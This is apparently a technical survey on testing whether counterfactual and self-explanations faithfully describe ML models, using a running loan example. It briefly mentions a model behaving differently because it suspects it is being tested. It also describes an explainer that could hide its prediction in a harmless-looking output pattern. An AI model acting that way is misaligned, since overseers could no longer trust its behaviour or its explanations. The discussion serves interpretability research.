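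Naming the cause unprompted is closer to what the loan officer wants, but it is harder than answering a question about a proposed edit. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to write full explanations that list the causes and the experiments supporting them. On planted cues, Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at attributing its answer to the cue rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus's 64%. Qwen3-8B did not improve. It learned to attribute its answers to the cue often, but on moral judgements it did so almost as often when the cue did not matter (82%) as when it did (84%).

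On the real conversations, the researchers gave the full explanations to five simulators of different strengths. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped the weaker simulators but misled the stronger ones, because they confidently described specific counterfactuals that were often wrong. This is a serious problem for a bank, since loan officers are least likely to check an explanation that is confident and detailed.

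Self-explanations may be more useful for simple decisions. Karvonen and colleagues mention a more positive result from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), who found that self-explanations helped observers predict classifications of tabular data. A loan application is more like that data than like a long conversation about code.

### Reading the model's activations did not help

A network's activations might contain information about causes that is missing from the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading them. Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Natural-language autoencoders describe an activation in words, and sparse autoencoders break an activation down into labelled features. Opus 4.8 judged claims about Gemma-3-27B with and without each tool.

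None of the tools improved Opus's predictions. Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool, on the same scale where guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with two of them, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

The outputs often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely said that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's outputs stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. The experiment excluded tools that alter activations, since altering them would come close to running the counterfactual. It therefore shows only that these tools did not extract useful information from the network's internals, which may still hold it.

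### Self-knowledge or good prediction

A trained model could predict its own behaviour by drawing on the computation that produces its decisions, which researchers call privileged access. It could also learn from the training data how a model like itself tends to behave, as an outsider could. The usual test is to train a second model on the same data about the first. If the first model predicts its own behaviour better than the second model does, privileged access is a plausible reason.

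Results conflict on whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effect of hints on Qwen3-8B, and it was right 58.1% of the time, compared with 83.4% for Qwen3-8B predicting itself. Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of model families and sizes on their more varied claims and found no advantage for self-prediction in either direction. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that a model has to learn its general habits first and needs more data to do so when the causes are varied.

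This comparison can also mislead when the two models differ in ability or in how they process text. Guo, Ruis and colleagues instead looked inside a single model. For pairs of questions with the same hint but different answers, they copied activations from one question to the other, one position at a time, and measured how far each copy moved the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 across positions, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty on changed answers.

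The high correlation suggests that the answer and the explanation share much of their computation, but it is not conclusive. A model that worked out its likely answer separately would also have to read the question, and copied activations would disturb that reading too. The correlation is lower without the penalty, which makes it less likely that disturbed reading explains all of it.

A more decisive test would change how the model decides without changing anything an outsider could read. For example, a researcher could weaken the part of the network that makes it follow hints, without training it further on explanations. If the explanations draw on the decision process, the model should start reporting that hints no longer matter. If they come from learned habits, it should keep giving the old explanations. The nonsense questions come close to this test, but the comparison model had never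 learned the new answers, so it lacked the relevant knowledge as well as access to the decision process.

The distinction matters mainly when no one can check the explanation, as someone could for the loan officer by running the altered application. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved well because it suspected, without writing so, that it was being tested. An explanation based on learned habits could be right about thousands of ordinary prompts and still be wrong in that case.

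## Checking that a built-in counterfactual is faithful

A built-in design guarantees that a counterfactual comes from the model itself, or that the model's training took counterfactuals into account, but not that the counterfactual represents the model correctly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that models designed to explain themselves should undergo the same tests as post hoc methods. Their example is attention, a set of weights that show how heavily a language network draws on each position in a text. Researchers treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until later tests cast doubt on them. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues explain in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) that the network may mix information from different words before it applies the weights, so a high weight at one position doesn't prove that the word there mattered. A concept bottleneck has a similar problem,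 because only the step from concepts to decision can be inspected.

A valid counterfactual is a true statement about the model at one point. Suppose an applicant has income 4 and debt 2, and a generator proposes income 4.6 and debt 1.2 as a change that would have led to approval. The proposal is valid, since the score would be 4.6 − 2.4 − 1 = 1.2. But it is 1.0 away from the application, while the nearest counterfactual, (4.2, 1.6), is only 0.45 away. The applicant may also conclude from the changes of 0.6 in income and 0.8 in debt that the two matter about equally, although each unit of debt counts twice as much. The proposal also doesn't show what the bank would decide for an applicant with slightly less income.

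The same problem is worse in a neural network, where valid counterfactuals for one input can look completely different from each other. They all match the model's prediction, so validity can't show which of them represents the model best. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* therefore rejects validity as a measure of faithfulness.

### A test procedure

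A useful check must be able to refute the explanation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues. The following steps all meet that condition except the last, which measures something other than faithfulness:

1. Round the counterfactual to values that the features can really take, and feed it back into the predictor.
2. Compare its distance from the original with the best answer of a strong search.
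3. Test whether it survives small changes and retraining.
4. Train an identical predictor without the explanation objective and compare the two.
5. Measure plausibility, and report it separately.

Validity is checked before distance because the distance to an invalid answer is meaningless. An application with income 4.1 and debt 1.8 is 0.22 away from the original, half the distance of the nearest counterfactual, but it scores −0.5 and the bank would refuse it. If the average distance included such answers, a generator that failed more often would look better.

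### Rounding and feeding back

Generators output arbitrary decimals, while real features often come in whole numbers or fixed steps. Suppose the bank records amounts to the nearest thousand and the generator proposes income 4.34 and debt 1.66. This scores 0.02, just enough for approval. After rounding, the proposal is income 4.3 and debt 1.7, which scores −0.1, too low for approval.

*DECE* (2020), which describes a tool for exploring a model's decisions, calls validity after rounding "post-hoc validity" and gives the example of a patient's number of pregnancies. To repair a counterfactual that fails, the tool finds the feature with the strongest influence on the search's loss, moves it by at least one legal step, and repeats this until the decision changes or it reaches a step limit. In the loan example, lowering the debt by one more thousand gives (4.3, 1.6), which scores 0.1.

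A reviewer should measure validity on the rounded counterfactual, since that is what the applicant will read. The reviewer should also report separately how often a request returns no answer.

### Comparing with a strong search

The generator's counterfactual, (4.6, 1.2), has an excess distance of 1.0 − 0.45 = 0.55. Mayne and colleagues applied the same kind of measure to language models. A neural network has no formula for the nearest counterfactual, but an ordinary gradient search can prove that a generator's answer is too far away by finding a closer one. Failing to find one proves very little, because the search may have got stuck.

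An exact search can settle the question. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) translates the model, the distance and any limits on the features into logical formulas. A solver then determines whether any counterfactual exists within a given distance, and repeating this for different distances gives lower and upper bounds on the minimum. In the loan example, the solver would find no counterfactual within a distance of 0.4, but would find one within 0.5. The reviewer then knows, without needing the exact minimum, that the generator's answer is at least twice as far away as necessary.

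*Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) uses mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, for neural networks. On networks of the size used in decisions such as lending, this method ran faster than gradient search. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna and Emine, 2026) covers models that combine many decision trees. The output of such a model changes only at the thresholds in its trees, so a solver can treat each feature as a finite list of intervals.

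Khouna and Emine also warn that, because of their errors, approximate methods can give some people useful advice and others advice to make larger changes than necessary. An average excess distance would not show this difference, so a reviewer should also look at the worst cases and at different groups of applicants.

Distance alone doesn't show which changes were necessary, but undoing them one at a time does. If the applicant's income goes back to 4 and the debt stays at 1.2, the score is 0.6 and the bank still approves, so the higher income was unnecessary. If the debt goes back to 2 and the income stays at 4.6, the score is −0.4 and the bank refuses, so the lower debt was necessary. An applicant who followed the generator's answer might have spent a year trying to earn more when reducing the debt was enough.

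### Why no generator can promise the nearest answer

There is a theoretical reason why exact search becomes very slow on some models. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys how long it takes to find the nearest counterfactual. For single linear classifiers and decision trees, known algorithms run in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For neural networks and tree ensembles, the problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for a large class of other problems for which none has been found, so most researchers believe that none exists (the conjecture known as P ≠ NP).

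Finding a nearly optimal answer is also hard. Artelt and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for minimising the objective of Wachter and colleagues can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^p(n) of the optimum, where n is the size of the model and p is any polynomial. This holds even for neural networks with one hidden layer, and for tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The factor applies to the whole objective, including the prediction loss, so a bad result may miss the requested output without being extremely far from the original input.

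Training and running a generator normally take polynomial time too, so no such procedure can guarantee near-optimal counterfactuals for every network, however well the losses are designed.

The theorems are about the worst case, so they don't contradict the fast exact searches on small networks. The theorems also assume yes-or-no inputs. Artelt and colleagues say the problem remains largely open for continuous features, such as income, and suggest that researchers usually aim for a reasonably good counterfactual instead of the best one. Where an application needs the best one, a developer may have to rule out some types of model.

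Built-in designs have an advantage here because the developer can choose a predictor for which the problem is easy. GdVAE does this with its linear rule in latent space, although the nearest latent point may not decode to the nearest image. Requiring plausibility can make the problem hard again. Finding the nearest plausible counterfactual is NP-complete even for a linear classifier if a neural network determines what is plausible.

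### Small changes and retraining

"Robust" can mean several things for a counterfactual. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists four of them: similar people get similar explanations, the advice still works if someone follows it imperfectly, it works on several models trained for the same task, and it still works after the model changes.

In the loan example, an applicant who aims for (4.2, 1.6) but ends up with a debt of 1.62 scores −0.04 and is refused again. The generator's suggestion of (4.6, 1.2) leaves plenty of room for such errors. It would also still be approved under the bank's later formula, income − 2 × debt − 1.2, with a score of 1.0. Its excess distance therefore has some value, and a reviewer who penalises distance without testing stability will favour fragile advice.

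Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested whether counterfactuals still hold after a model changes. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals with eight methods, and checked them against 200 changed versions of each network. The eight kinds of change included new random starting weights, added or deleted data, a different architecture, and small random changes to the trained weights.

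The table shows the share of valid counterfactuals that stayed valid, averaged over all the changes, for two of the datasets. Distance is the average change per feature, divided by the feature's median absolute deviation. AP∆S tests each candidate against small random changes to the network's weights. RobX moves the candidate towards a training case around which the model's output is stable.

| Method | Still valid: breast cancer | Still valid: HELOC | Distance: breast cancer | Distance: HELOC |
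|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of Wachter and colleagues | 67.8% | 52.1% | 1.16 | 0.44 |
| AP∆S | 58.5% | 94.7% | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Nearest real case | 94.8% | 83.1% | 1.55 | 0.86 |
| RobX (balanced setting) | 99.9% | 100.0% | 1.92 | 0.96 |

Almost half of the counterfactuals that the ordinary search found on HELOC failed after a change. Counterfactuals that stayed valid usually required larger changes from the applicant, but on HELOC, AP∆S found counterfactuals that stayed valid more often and required smaller changes than those from the ordinary search.

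Robustness depended heavily on the kind of change. On the breast cancer data, 94% of AP∆S's counterfactuals survived small changes to the weights, but only 11% survived when the network was retrained from new starting weights. The small changes altered only about 1% of the networks' predictions on average, while retraining altered 4.6%. Calling a counterfactual robust therefore means little without saying what kind of change it survived. Kostrzewa and Zięba also warn against reporting robustness alone. On wine data, one method scored 93.1% for robustness, but only 72.8% of its counterfactuals were valid before the network changed, so just 68% of requests produced a counterfactual that stayed valid.

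A counterfactual that fails after retraining may still be perfectly faithful to the original model. The failure shows that the counterfactual depended on chance features of one training run. That matters to an applicant who needs months to follow the advice, but much less to an auditor who wants to know why the bank refused the loan last week.

A faithful generator can give very different counterfactuals for similar inputs. When two parts of a curved boundary are almost equally close, a tiny change in the applicant's data can move the true nearest counterfactual from one part to the other. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common assumption that an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs with similar outputs in different ways. That assumption is too strict for counterfactuals. A jump in a generator's output is a reason to run the exact search on both inputs, and it counts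 as an error only if the search finds no such jump.

### Comparing with a plain predictor

The next step is to find out how the explanation objective changed the model's decisions. A reviewer can train the same architecture on the same data without that objective, then compare the two predictors' accuracy, their sensitivity to each feature, and how often they disagree. It is also worth attacking both predictors with adversarial examples, because a validity loss can make a predictor erratic, as CounterNet's second lemma shows.

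Comparing one pair of models is not enough, because networks that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 4.6% of predictions in Kostrzewa and Zięba's experiments. If the built-in predictor disagrees with the plain one on 4% of applicants, chance could explain all of it. To show a real difference, the reviewer needs several training runs of each version, and the two versions should differ clearly more from each other than runs of the same version do. CounterNet should show no such difference, because the generator's losses never update the predictor. If one appears, the code probably fails to freeze the right weights.

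The reviewer should run the same search on both predictors and report validity alongside distance, because having fewer valid counterfactuals can make the average distance look better. In Altmeyer and colleagues' results for overlapping clusters with a protected feature, distance fell by 41%, but validity also fell from 56% to 34%.

### When a realistic counterfactual hides a poor model

Many built-in designs include a component that keeps counterfactuals realistic, such as VCNet's decoder, but this component can conceal defects in the predictor. Suppose a bank's network has learned to approve anyone whose recorded debt is exactly 0, because the bank left that field blank for its most trusted customers. The network refuses an applicant with income 0.5 and debt 0.1. A plain search would find that reducing the debt to 0 is enough for approval, which is absurd for someone with such a low income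 and would alert the bank to the defect. A generator trained on real borrowers might instead propose income 1.2 and debt 0.1. This counterfactual is also valid and looks much more sensible, so nobody who reads it would suspect a defect.

ECCCo, the search that worked best in counterfactual training, tries to avoid this. The full version, from *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, minimises

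classification loss + λ₁ · distance + λ₂ · energy + λ₃ · uncertainty

The energy is the same negative logit that counterfactual training uses. The uncertainty term is based on conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to list every class that the model can't rule out at a chosen error rate. The term penalises inputs whose list contains more than one class. The method uses no separate generative model, so an unrealistic counterfactual suggests a problem with the classifier.

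To measure faithfulness, the researchers drew samples from the classifier, using the same partly random steps towards lower energy that joint energy-based models use in training. Unfaithfulness is the average distance from a counterfactual to these samples, and implausibility is its average distance to real cases of the target class. The table shows the results on California Housing for an ensemble of ordinary networks and an ensemble of joint energy-based models, and lower numbers are better. REVISE is a method that searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder.

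| Search | Implausibility: ordinary | Implausibility: energy-based | Unfaithfulness: ordinary | Unfaithfulness: energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.58 | 0.59 | 3.96 | 1.39 |
| ECCCo | 1.94 | 0.69 | 3.69 | 1.40 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 1.13 | 0.99 | 4.04 | 1.71 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were equally plausible for the ordinary and energy-based ensembles, although the ordinary one had learned a far less realistic picture of the data. Someone who saw only those counterfactuals couldn't have told which model was better. ECCCo's counterfactuals revealed the difference because they were far less plausible for the ordinary ensemble. For the energy-based ensemble, REVISE and ECCCo were about equally faithful, so a generative prior does little harm to faithfulness when the model has learned much the same thing as the prior.

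The evidence that ECCCo is the most faithful method is weaker. Its score on the ordinary ensemble was only 9% better than the ordinary search's. The measure is also biased towards ECCCo, because ECCCo lowers the same energy that the researchers used to draw their samples.

A deeper problem is that the model's decisions don't determine the energy, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can differ between inputs, which would change which inputs the samples favour. Two classifiers could therefore give every applicant the same probability of approval but assign different unfaithfulness scores to the same counterfactual. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common assumption that an explanation method is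 unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make identical decisions. The energy-based measure fails that standard.

The measure is easier to defend for energy-based models, whose training fits the level of the logits to the data. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that ordinary training does this to some extent too. For an ordinary classifier, a reviewer should treat the measure as a supplement to the tests of validity, distance and stability.

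A reviewer can also check whether the generator depends on the predictor at all. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that some explanation methods produce the same output after researchers randomise the model's weights, so they explain nothing about the model. To test for this, the reviewer can randomise only the predictor's last layers and rerun the unchanged generator. If the counterfactuals hardly change, they mostly reflect what the generator learned about applicants in general.

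### Measures that mislead

Plausibility must be measured separately, and several common measures reward something other than plausibility. Hvilshøj and colleagues tested these measures on image counterfactuals from three methods: the search of Wachter and colleagues, a search guided by a typical example of the target class, and their own ECINN. The table shows the results for handwritten digits. IM2 compares reconstructions of the counterfactual by two autoencoders, one trained on the target class and one on all classes. The last column shows how a separately trained classifier judges the counterfactual. Lower is better in every column except the last.

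| Method | Distance | IM2 (× 100) | Fréchet distance | Second classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of Wachter and colleagues | 16 | 2.46 | 25 | 48% |
| Search guided by a typical example | 43 | 1.94 | 174 | 39% |
| ECINN | 99 | 1.47 | 38 | 92% |

The Wachter search scored best on both distance from the original image and Fréchet distance, a standard measure of realism. But its changes were tiny and resembled adversarial examples, and a person would have had trouble recognising the target digit. In one case, a seven that still looked like a seven scored ten times better on distance than a version that had clearly become a nine.

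IM2 ranks the methods sensibly here, but its scores for single images can be badly wrong. It gave an almost black picture a better score than a readable eight, presumably because the black picture contained so little to reconstruct. On photographs of faces, IM2 and a related measure, IM1, gave all three methods nearly the same score. The Fréchet distance, which had been misleading on digits, ranked the methods correctly on faces.

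Scores from different papers may not be comparable. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixels from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −0.5 to 0.5, the Wachter search's IM2 score fell from 2.46 to 0.55 for the same counterfactuals. A poor method tested on one scale can therefore appear better than a good method tested on the other.

They recommend combining a measure of realism with one based on other classifiers. Besides the second classifier in the table, they propose the Label Variation Score, which uses a separate classifier for each labelled attribute and measures how much each classifier's prediction changes. If a counterfactual adds makeup to a face, the prediction for lipstick should change too, but the prediction for smiling should not.

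Tiny changes are less likely to score well on these measures, because they rarely affect a different model in the same way. For the same reason, the measures are unsuitable for testing faithfulness. If the bank's network approves every application with a debt of 0 and no other model does, the most revealing counterfactual will get a low score from a second classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise argue that no test of faithfulness should use human judgement or correct labels, since both reflect what a model ought to do.

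### A more faithful explanation or a different model?

Training a model to produce explanations can change its decision rule, as it did when CF-CBM almost stopped using colour. It is debatable whether such a change makes the explanations more faithful or just replaces the model with one that is easier to explain.

The loan example supports the view that it is a replacement. Suppose training for recourse changes the bank's rule to income − 2.5 × debt ≥ 0. The applicant's counterfactual debt was 1.5 under the old model and is 1.6 under the new one. Each counterfactual is exactly right about its own model, so the training can't have made the explanation more faithful. It changed the rule that the explanation describes. A researcher who wants to know what ordinary networks rely on learns nothing about them from a network trained to rely on something else.

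The opposite view is that if many models fit the data about equally well, the bank may as well pick one that it can explain. The bank will use only one model, and there is no special reason to think ordinary training produces the true one, since changing just the starting weights changes several percent of the decisions. Madsen and colleagues present this as a promising approach in its own right, in which the developer trains the model until a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it.

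This argument is strongest when the explanation is only an approximation. A generator, a decoder or a short sentence always leaves something out, and some models are easier to approximate than others. VCNet's counterfactuals changed the decision far more often when the predictor and autoencoder were trained together than when the autoencoder was trained later. GdVAE's consistency loss trains the encoder to represent decoded images as the formula specifies. In both cases, the explanation's error relative to its own model fell, so the explanation did become more faithful.

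On California Housing, with the search of Wachter and colleagues, replacing the ordinary ensemble with the energy-based one reduced unfaithfulness by more than half but implausibility by only about an eighth. The results can be interpreted either way, though most of the improvement in faithfulness seems to come from the model's own samples moving closer to the counterfactuals rather than from the search finding better counterfactuals.

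Madsen and colleagues also warn that training an explainer and a predictor together can make the explainer part of the black box. In earlier work on selecting important features, the explainer learned to encode the prediction in its choice of features. A counterfactual generator could do something similar by adding a harmless-looking pattern to its outputs, such as a particular combination of decimals, and the predictor could learn to approve anything with that pattern. The counterfactuals would then all be valid without explaining anything. Rounding the values or shifting them slightly would expose this, because the predictor would stop approving them. Madsen and colleagues add that explanations trained to be faithful may not be faithful on inputs unlike the training data, so the tests should include some unusual applicants.

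A reviewer can check whether training made the explanations more faithful or replaced the model with a different one. If the explanations became more faithful, the same explanation method should make smaller errors about the new model than about the old one. If an exact search already made no errors about the old model, any improvement in the counterfactuals comes from the different rule the new model learned. By this standard, counterfactual training and recourse training mainly replace the model.

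The bank can reasonably replace the model if it accepts the new model's accuracy and checks whom it now refuses. But counterfactuals from the new model don't explain the old model's refusals. A debt of 1.6 satisfies the new rule but scores −0.2 under the old one, so it would be false to tell an applicant refused by the old model that a debt of 1.6 would have changed the decision.

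## Comparing counterfactuals with attributive explanations and counterexamples

Even a perfectly faithful counterfactual describes only one way to reverse a decision. It doesn't show how much the applicant's debt contributed to the refusal, or whether a rule of thumb such as "an income of 5 is enough" is true of the bank's model. Attributive explanations deal with the first question and counterexamples with the second.

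### One refusal, explained three ways

An attribution needs a baseline, which is an input to compare the applicant with. Suppose the bank compares the applicant, who has income 4 and debt 2, with a borrower who has income 5 and debt 1. The borrower scores 2 and the applicant −1, a difference of −3. The lower income accounts for −1 of this and the higher debt for −2. If the baseline is instead a borrower with income 6 and debt 2, who scores 1, the difference is −2, and income accounts for all of it.

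Both sets of numbers are correct. A debt of 1.5 would have led to approval, so an applicant would be wrong to conclude from the zero that debt made no difference.

Counterfactuals depend in the same way on the distance measure, including the units. If the bank starts recording debt in thousands but keeps income in tens of thousands, cutting debt by 1,000 becomes the same distance as earning 10,000 more. The nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance then moves from an income of 42,000 and a debt of 16,000 to about 49,600 and 19,800, although the bank's rule and the applicant are the same. The attributions don't change. When the applicant is compared with the first borrower, the coefficient of debt becomes −0.2 and the difference in debt becomes 10, so the product is still −2.

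One valid counterfactual for the applicant is an income of 5 with the same debt. But the bank refuses a loan to an applicant with income 5 and debt 2.5, whose score is −1. This second case is a counterexample to the claim that an income of 5 is enough for anyone, but it doesn't show the first applicant what to change.

| Explanation | Question | Answer in the loan example | What would make it false |
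|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | How much did each feature contribute to the difference from a baseline? | Against (5, 1), income −1 and debt −2 | Moving a feature to its baseline value changes the score by a different amount |
| Counterfactual | What change would have led to approval? | A debt of 1.5 | The model still refuses, or a closer approved input exists when the claim is "nearest" |
| Counterexample | Is this general claim about the model true? | No, because the model refuses (5, 2.5) | The model approves (5, 2.5) |

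The table's test for attributions works only for rules that add up separate contributions, like the bank's. In a neural network, the effect of one feature usually depends on the others, and attribution methods differ in how they divide up the joint effects. If a method's attributions are supposed to add up to the total difference, a set that doesn't must be wrong. But the correct total doesn't show that the attributions are right, since −1.5 and −1.5 also add up to −3.

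### Using the counterfactual as the baseline

The counterfactual itself can serve as the baseline, so that the attribution explains the difference between refusal and approval. With (4.2, 1.6) as the baseline, the attributions are −0.2 for income and −0.8 for debt. With (4, 1.5), they are 0 and −1. The attributions still depend on a choice, but it is now the choice of distance measure, which determines the counterfactual.

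Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to image classifiers in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*. For each pair of classes, they train a network to translate images of one class into the other. They keep a translation only if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 80%, then run standard attribution methods with the translated image as the baseline instead of the usual image of zeros.

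To test a heatmap, they copy its highlighted region from the original image into the counterfactual and measure how far the classifier's output moves back towards the original class. Repeating this with larger and larger regions gives a score between 0 and 1, which is high if small regions restore the original decision. The table shows the scores for integrated gradients, for a map of the plain difference between the two images, and for random maps.

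| Dataset | Usual baseline | Counterfactual baseline | Plain difference | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Synapses in fly brains | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Odd or even number of triangles | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Which of three shapes is missing | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

With the usual baseline, integrated gradients did no better than chance at explaining which shape was missing, presumably because the evidence was something absent from the image. The test favours the counterfactual baseline because it swaps regions between the same two images that produced the heatmap. On three of the four datasets, the plain difference between the two images did at least as well, so most of the benefit there came from a good counterfactual. The attribution step mattered more for the synapse images, where the network can identify which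 neurotransmitter a synapse releases and human experts can't.

### SCOUT

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, avoid generating images altogether. Their method explains why a classifier chose class A and not class B by highlighting matching regions in two real photographs, the one in question and a randomly chosen one of class B. It works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap of how strongly each region supports class A.
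2. Make another for class B, and invert it by subtracting every value from the map's maximum.
3. Make a third heatmap of how much each region contributes to the classifier's confidence.
4. Multiply the three maps region by region, and keep the regions where the product exceeds a threshold.
5. Do the same for the photograph of class B, with the two classes swapped.

Suppose a classifier identifies a cardinal and a user asks why it is not a summer tanager, which is also red. The bird's red body might score 0.9 for cardinal and 0.8 for tanager, and its black face 0.7 for cardinal and 0.1 for tanager. Inverting the tanager scores gives 0 for the body and 0.7 for the face. If the confidence scores are 0.5 for the body and 0.9 for the face, multiplying the cardinal, inverted tanager and confidence scores gives 0 for the body and 0.44 for the face. An ordinary heatmap for "cardinal" would highlight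 the body most, although the body doesn't distinguish the two birds.

The confidence map sharpens the result when the heatmaps for two similar classes overlap. Wang and Vasconcelos tried three measures of confidence. Two of them, the highest class probability and a measure based on the spread of the probabilities, come from the classifier's output. The third, which worked best, comes from an extra network trained alongside the classifier to predict how difficult each image is. Only the third measure requires changes to training.

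SCOUT tested its heatmaps on the CUB bird photographs, in which annotators had marked 15 body parts and their features. These annotations made it possible to identify the parts that distinguish two species and check whether the highlighted regions contained them. Simulated beginners asked about a random species, while simulated experts asked about the species that a smaller network had predicted, which was usually a similar one. SCOUT located the distinguishing parts better than ordinary heatmaps for both groups, and the advantage was larger for the simulated experts.

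They also compared SCOUT with an earlier method that searches exhaustively for matching regions in the two photographs. On VGG16, a standard network, SCOUT's precision was 0.84 for beginners and 0.64 for experts, compared with 0.76 and 0.56 for the search. SCOUT processed 26.5 images per second, compared with 0.02 for the search. On a second network, ResNet-50, SCOUT was about 70 times as fast as the search, but its precision was only 0.03 to 0.04 higher. The two highlighted regions often covered different body parts, partly because each region was at most about 2% of the image. Larger regions matched considerably better.

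This evaluation measures whether SCOUT finds the real differences between birds, not whether its explanations are faithful to the network. If the network recognised a species by the branches behind it, a faithful heatmap would highlight the branches and score poorly. SCOUT also doesn't produce an altered input that could be fed back into the classifier, so its output is better described as a contrastive attribution than as a counterfactual in the sense used in the loan example.

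Wang and Vasconcelos also used the heatmaps to teach people to tell apart two warblers that can't be distinguished by colour alone. In a first test of 20 images, every learner answered "don't know". The learners then studied 10 pairs of photographs in which only the highlighted regions were bright, and took a second test of 20 images. They averaged 95%, compared with 77% for learners who saw the whole photographs and 60% for those who saw random regions.

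They don't report the number of learners, so it is hard to judge how precise these figures are. No group of learners studied ordinary heatmaps, so the benefit could come from highlighting a relevant region rather than from contrasting two classes. The experiment is good evidence that the explanations can teach people about birds, but it didn't test whether the learners understood the network.

### Necessary and sufficient features

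People often read an attribution as a list of the features that decided the outcome. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Kommiya Mothilal et al., 2021) tests this reading with two definitions. A feature's value is necessary for a decision if changing that feature alone can reverse the decision. It is sufficient if the decision stays the same however the other features change. In the loan example, the applicant's income and debt are each necessary for the refusal, but neither is sufficient.

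The researchers tested the top-ranked features from two popular attribution methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on random variations of the input. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over different combinations of the other features. To measure necessity, the researchers let a counterfactual search change only the feature in question and counted how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. To measure sufficiency, they fixed that feature, let the search change all the others, and measured how much its success rate fell. They used 200 test cases from each of three datasets on income and credit.

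On German credit records, the necessity of each of the three top-ranked features was at most 50% and often below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together reversed the decision almost every time. Sufficiency was close to zero on two datasets, because the search could nearly always reverse the decision without changing the feature being tested. Even on LendingClub data, where the loan grade dominates the predictions, its sufficiency stayed below 20% in most tests.

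Some of these figures make attributions look worse than they are. Naturally, 17 features together can do more than one. The necessity score also falls when the researchers request more counterfactuals, since a yes-or-no feature has only one other value, and changing it alone can't produce eight different counterfactuals. But the low sufficiency is harder to dismiss. A bank that lists the three "most important" features has not shown that those features were enough to cause the refusal.

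Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues also turned counterfactuals into attributions by counting how often each feature changed across a set of counterfactuals. On the German data, they used DiCE, which searches for a varied set, and the resulting attributions had correlations below 0.25, sometimes negative, with those from LIME and SHAP. In 98% of the test cases, DiCE's top two features were those that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average. However, DiCE's objective rewards variety, so it may change features that didn't need to change.

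Attribution methods can also disagree with each other. For a model that uses 222 features to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital, the scores from LIME and SHAP had almost no correlation. LIME ranked demographic features low, so the model would look fair to someone who used LIME alone. SHAP and the counterfactuals gave those features more importance. Changing the feature that LIME ranked third produced about twice as many counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first.

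### Sufficient reasons and contrastive reasons

These measurements depend on searches that can miss counterfactuals. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, replace them with exact logical definitions for a given input:

- A sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take.
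- A contrastive reason is a set of features that can reverse the decision by changing, while all the others keep their values.

Both sets must be minimal, meaning that the property fails if any feature is removed. Ignatiev and colleagues call them abductive and contrastive explanations. They prove that each abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection.

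The applicant with income 4 and debt 2 could get the loan by changing only income or only debt, so {income} and {debt} are both contrastive reasons. A hitting set must contain a member of each, so the only sufficient reason is {income, debt}. This also follows from the definition, because an income of 4 doesn't guarantee refusal (the debt might be 1.5) and neither does a debt of 2 (the income might be 5).

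The first half can be proved as follows. If a set of features does not guarantee the decision, then some change to the remaining features reverses it. Those remaining features must therefore include a whole contrastive reason, so the original set contains no part of that reason. It follows that a set containing at least one feature from every contrastive reason guarantees the decision.

The result depends on which values are possible. The applicant with income 0.5 has no debt. If debt can't be negative, changing it can only lower the score, so {income} is the only contrastive reason and the only sufficient one. Allowing negative debt would make {debt} a contrastive reason too, and the sufficient reason would need both features.

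Now suppose the bank also requires a verified address, which this applicant lacks. The low income and the missing verification each guarantee refusal, so there are two sufficient reasons. The only contrastive reason is {income, address}. If the bank gave just one of the sufficient reasons, the explanation would be true, but an applicant who fixed that problem would still be refused.

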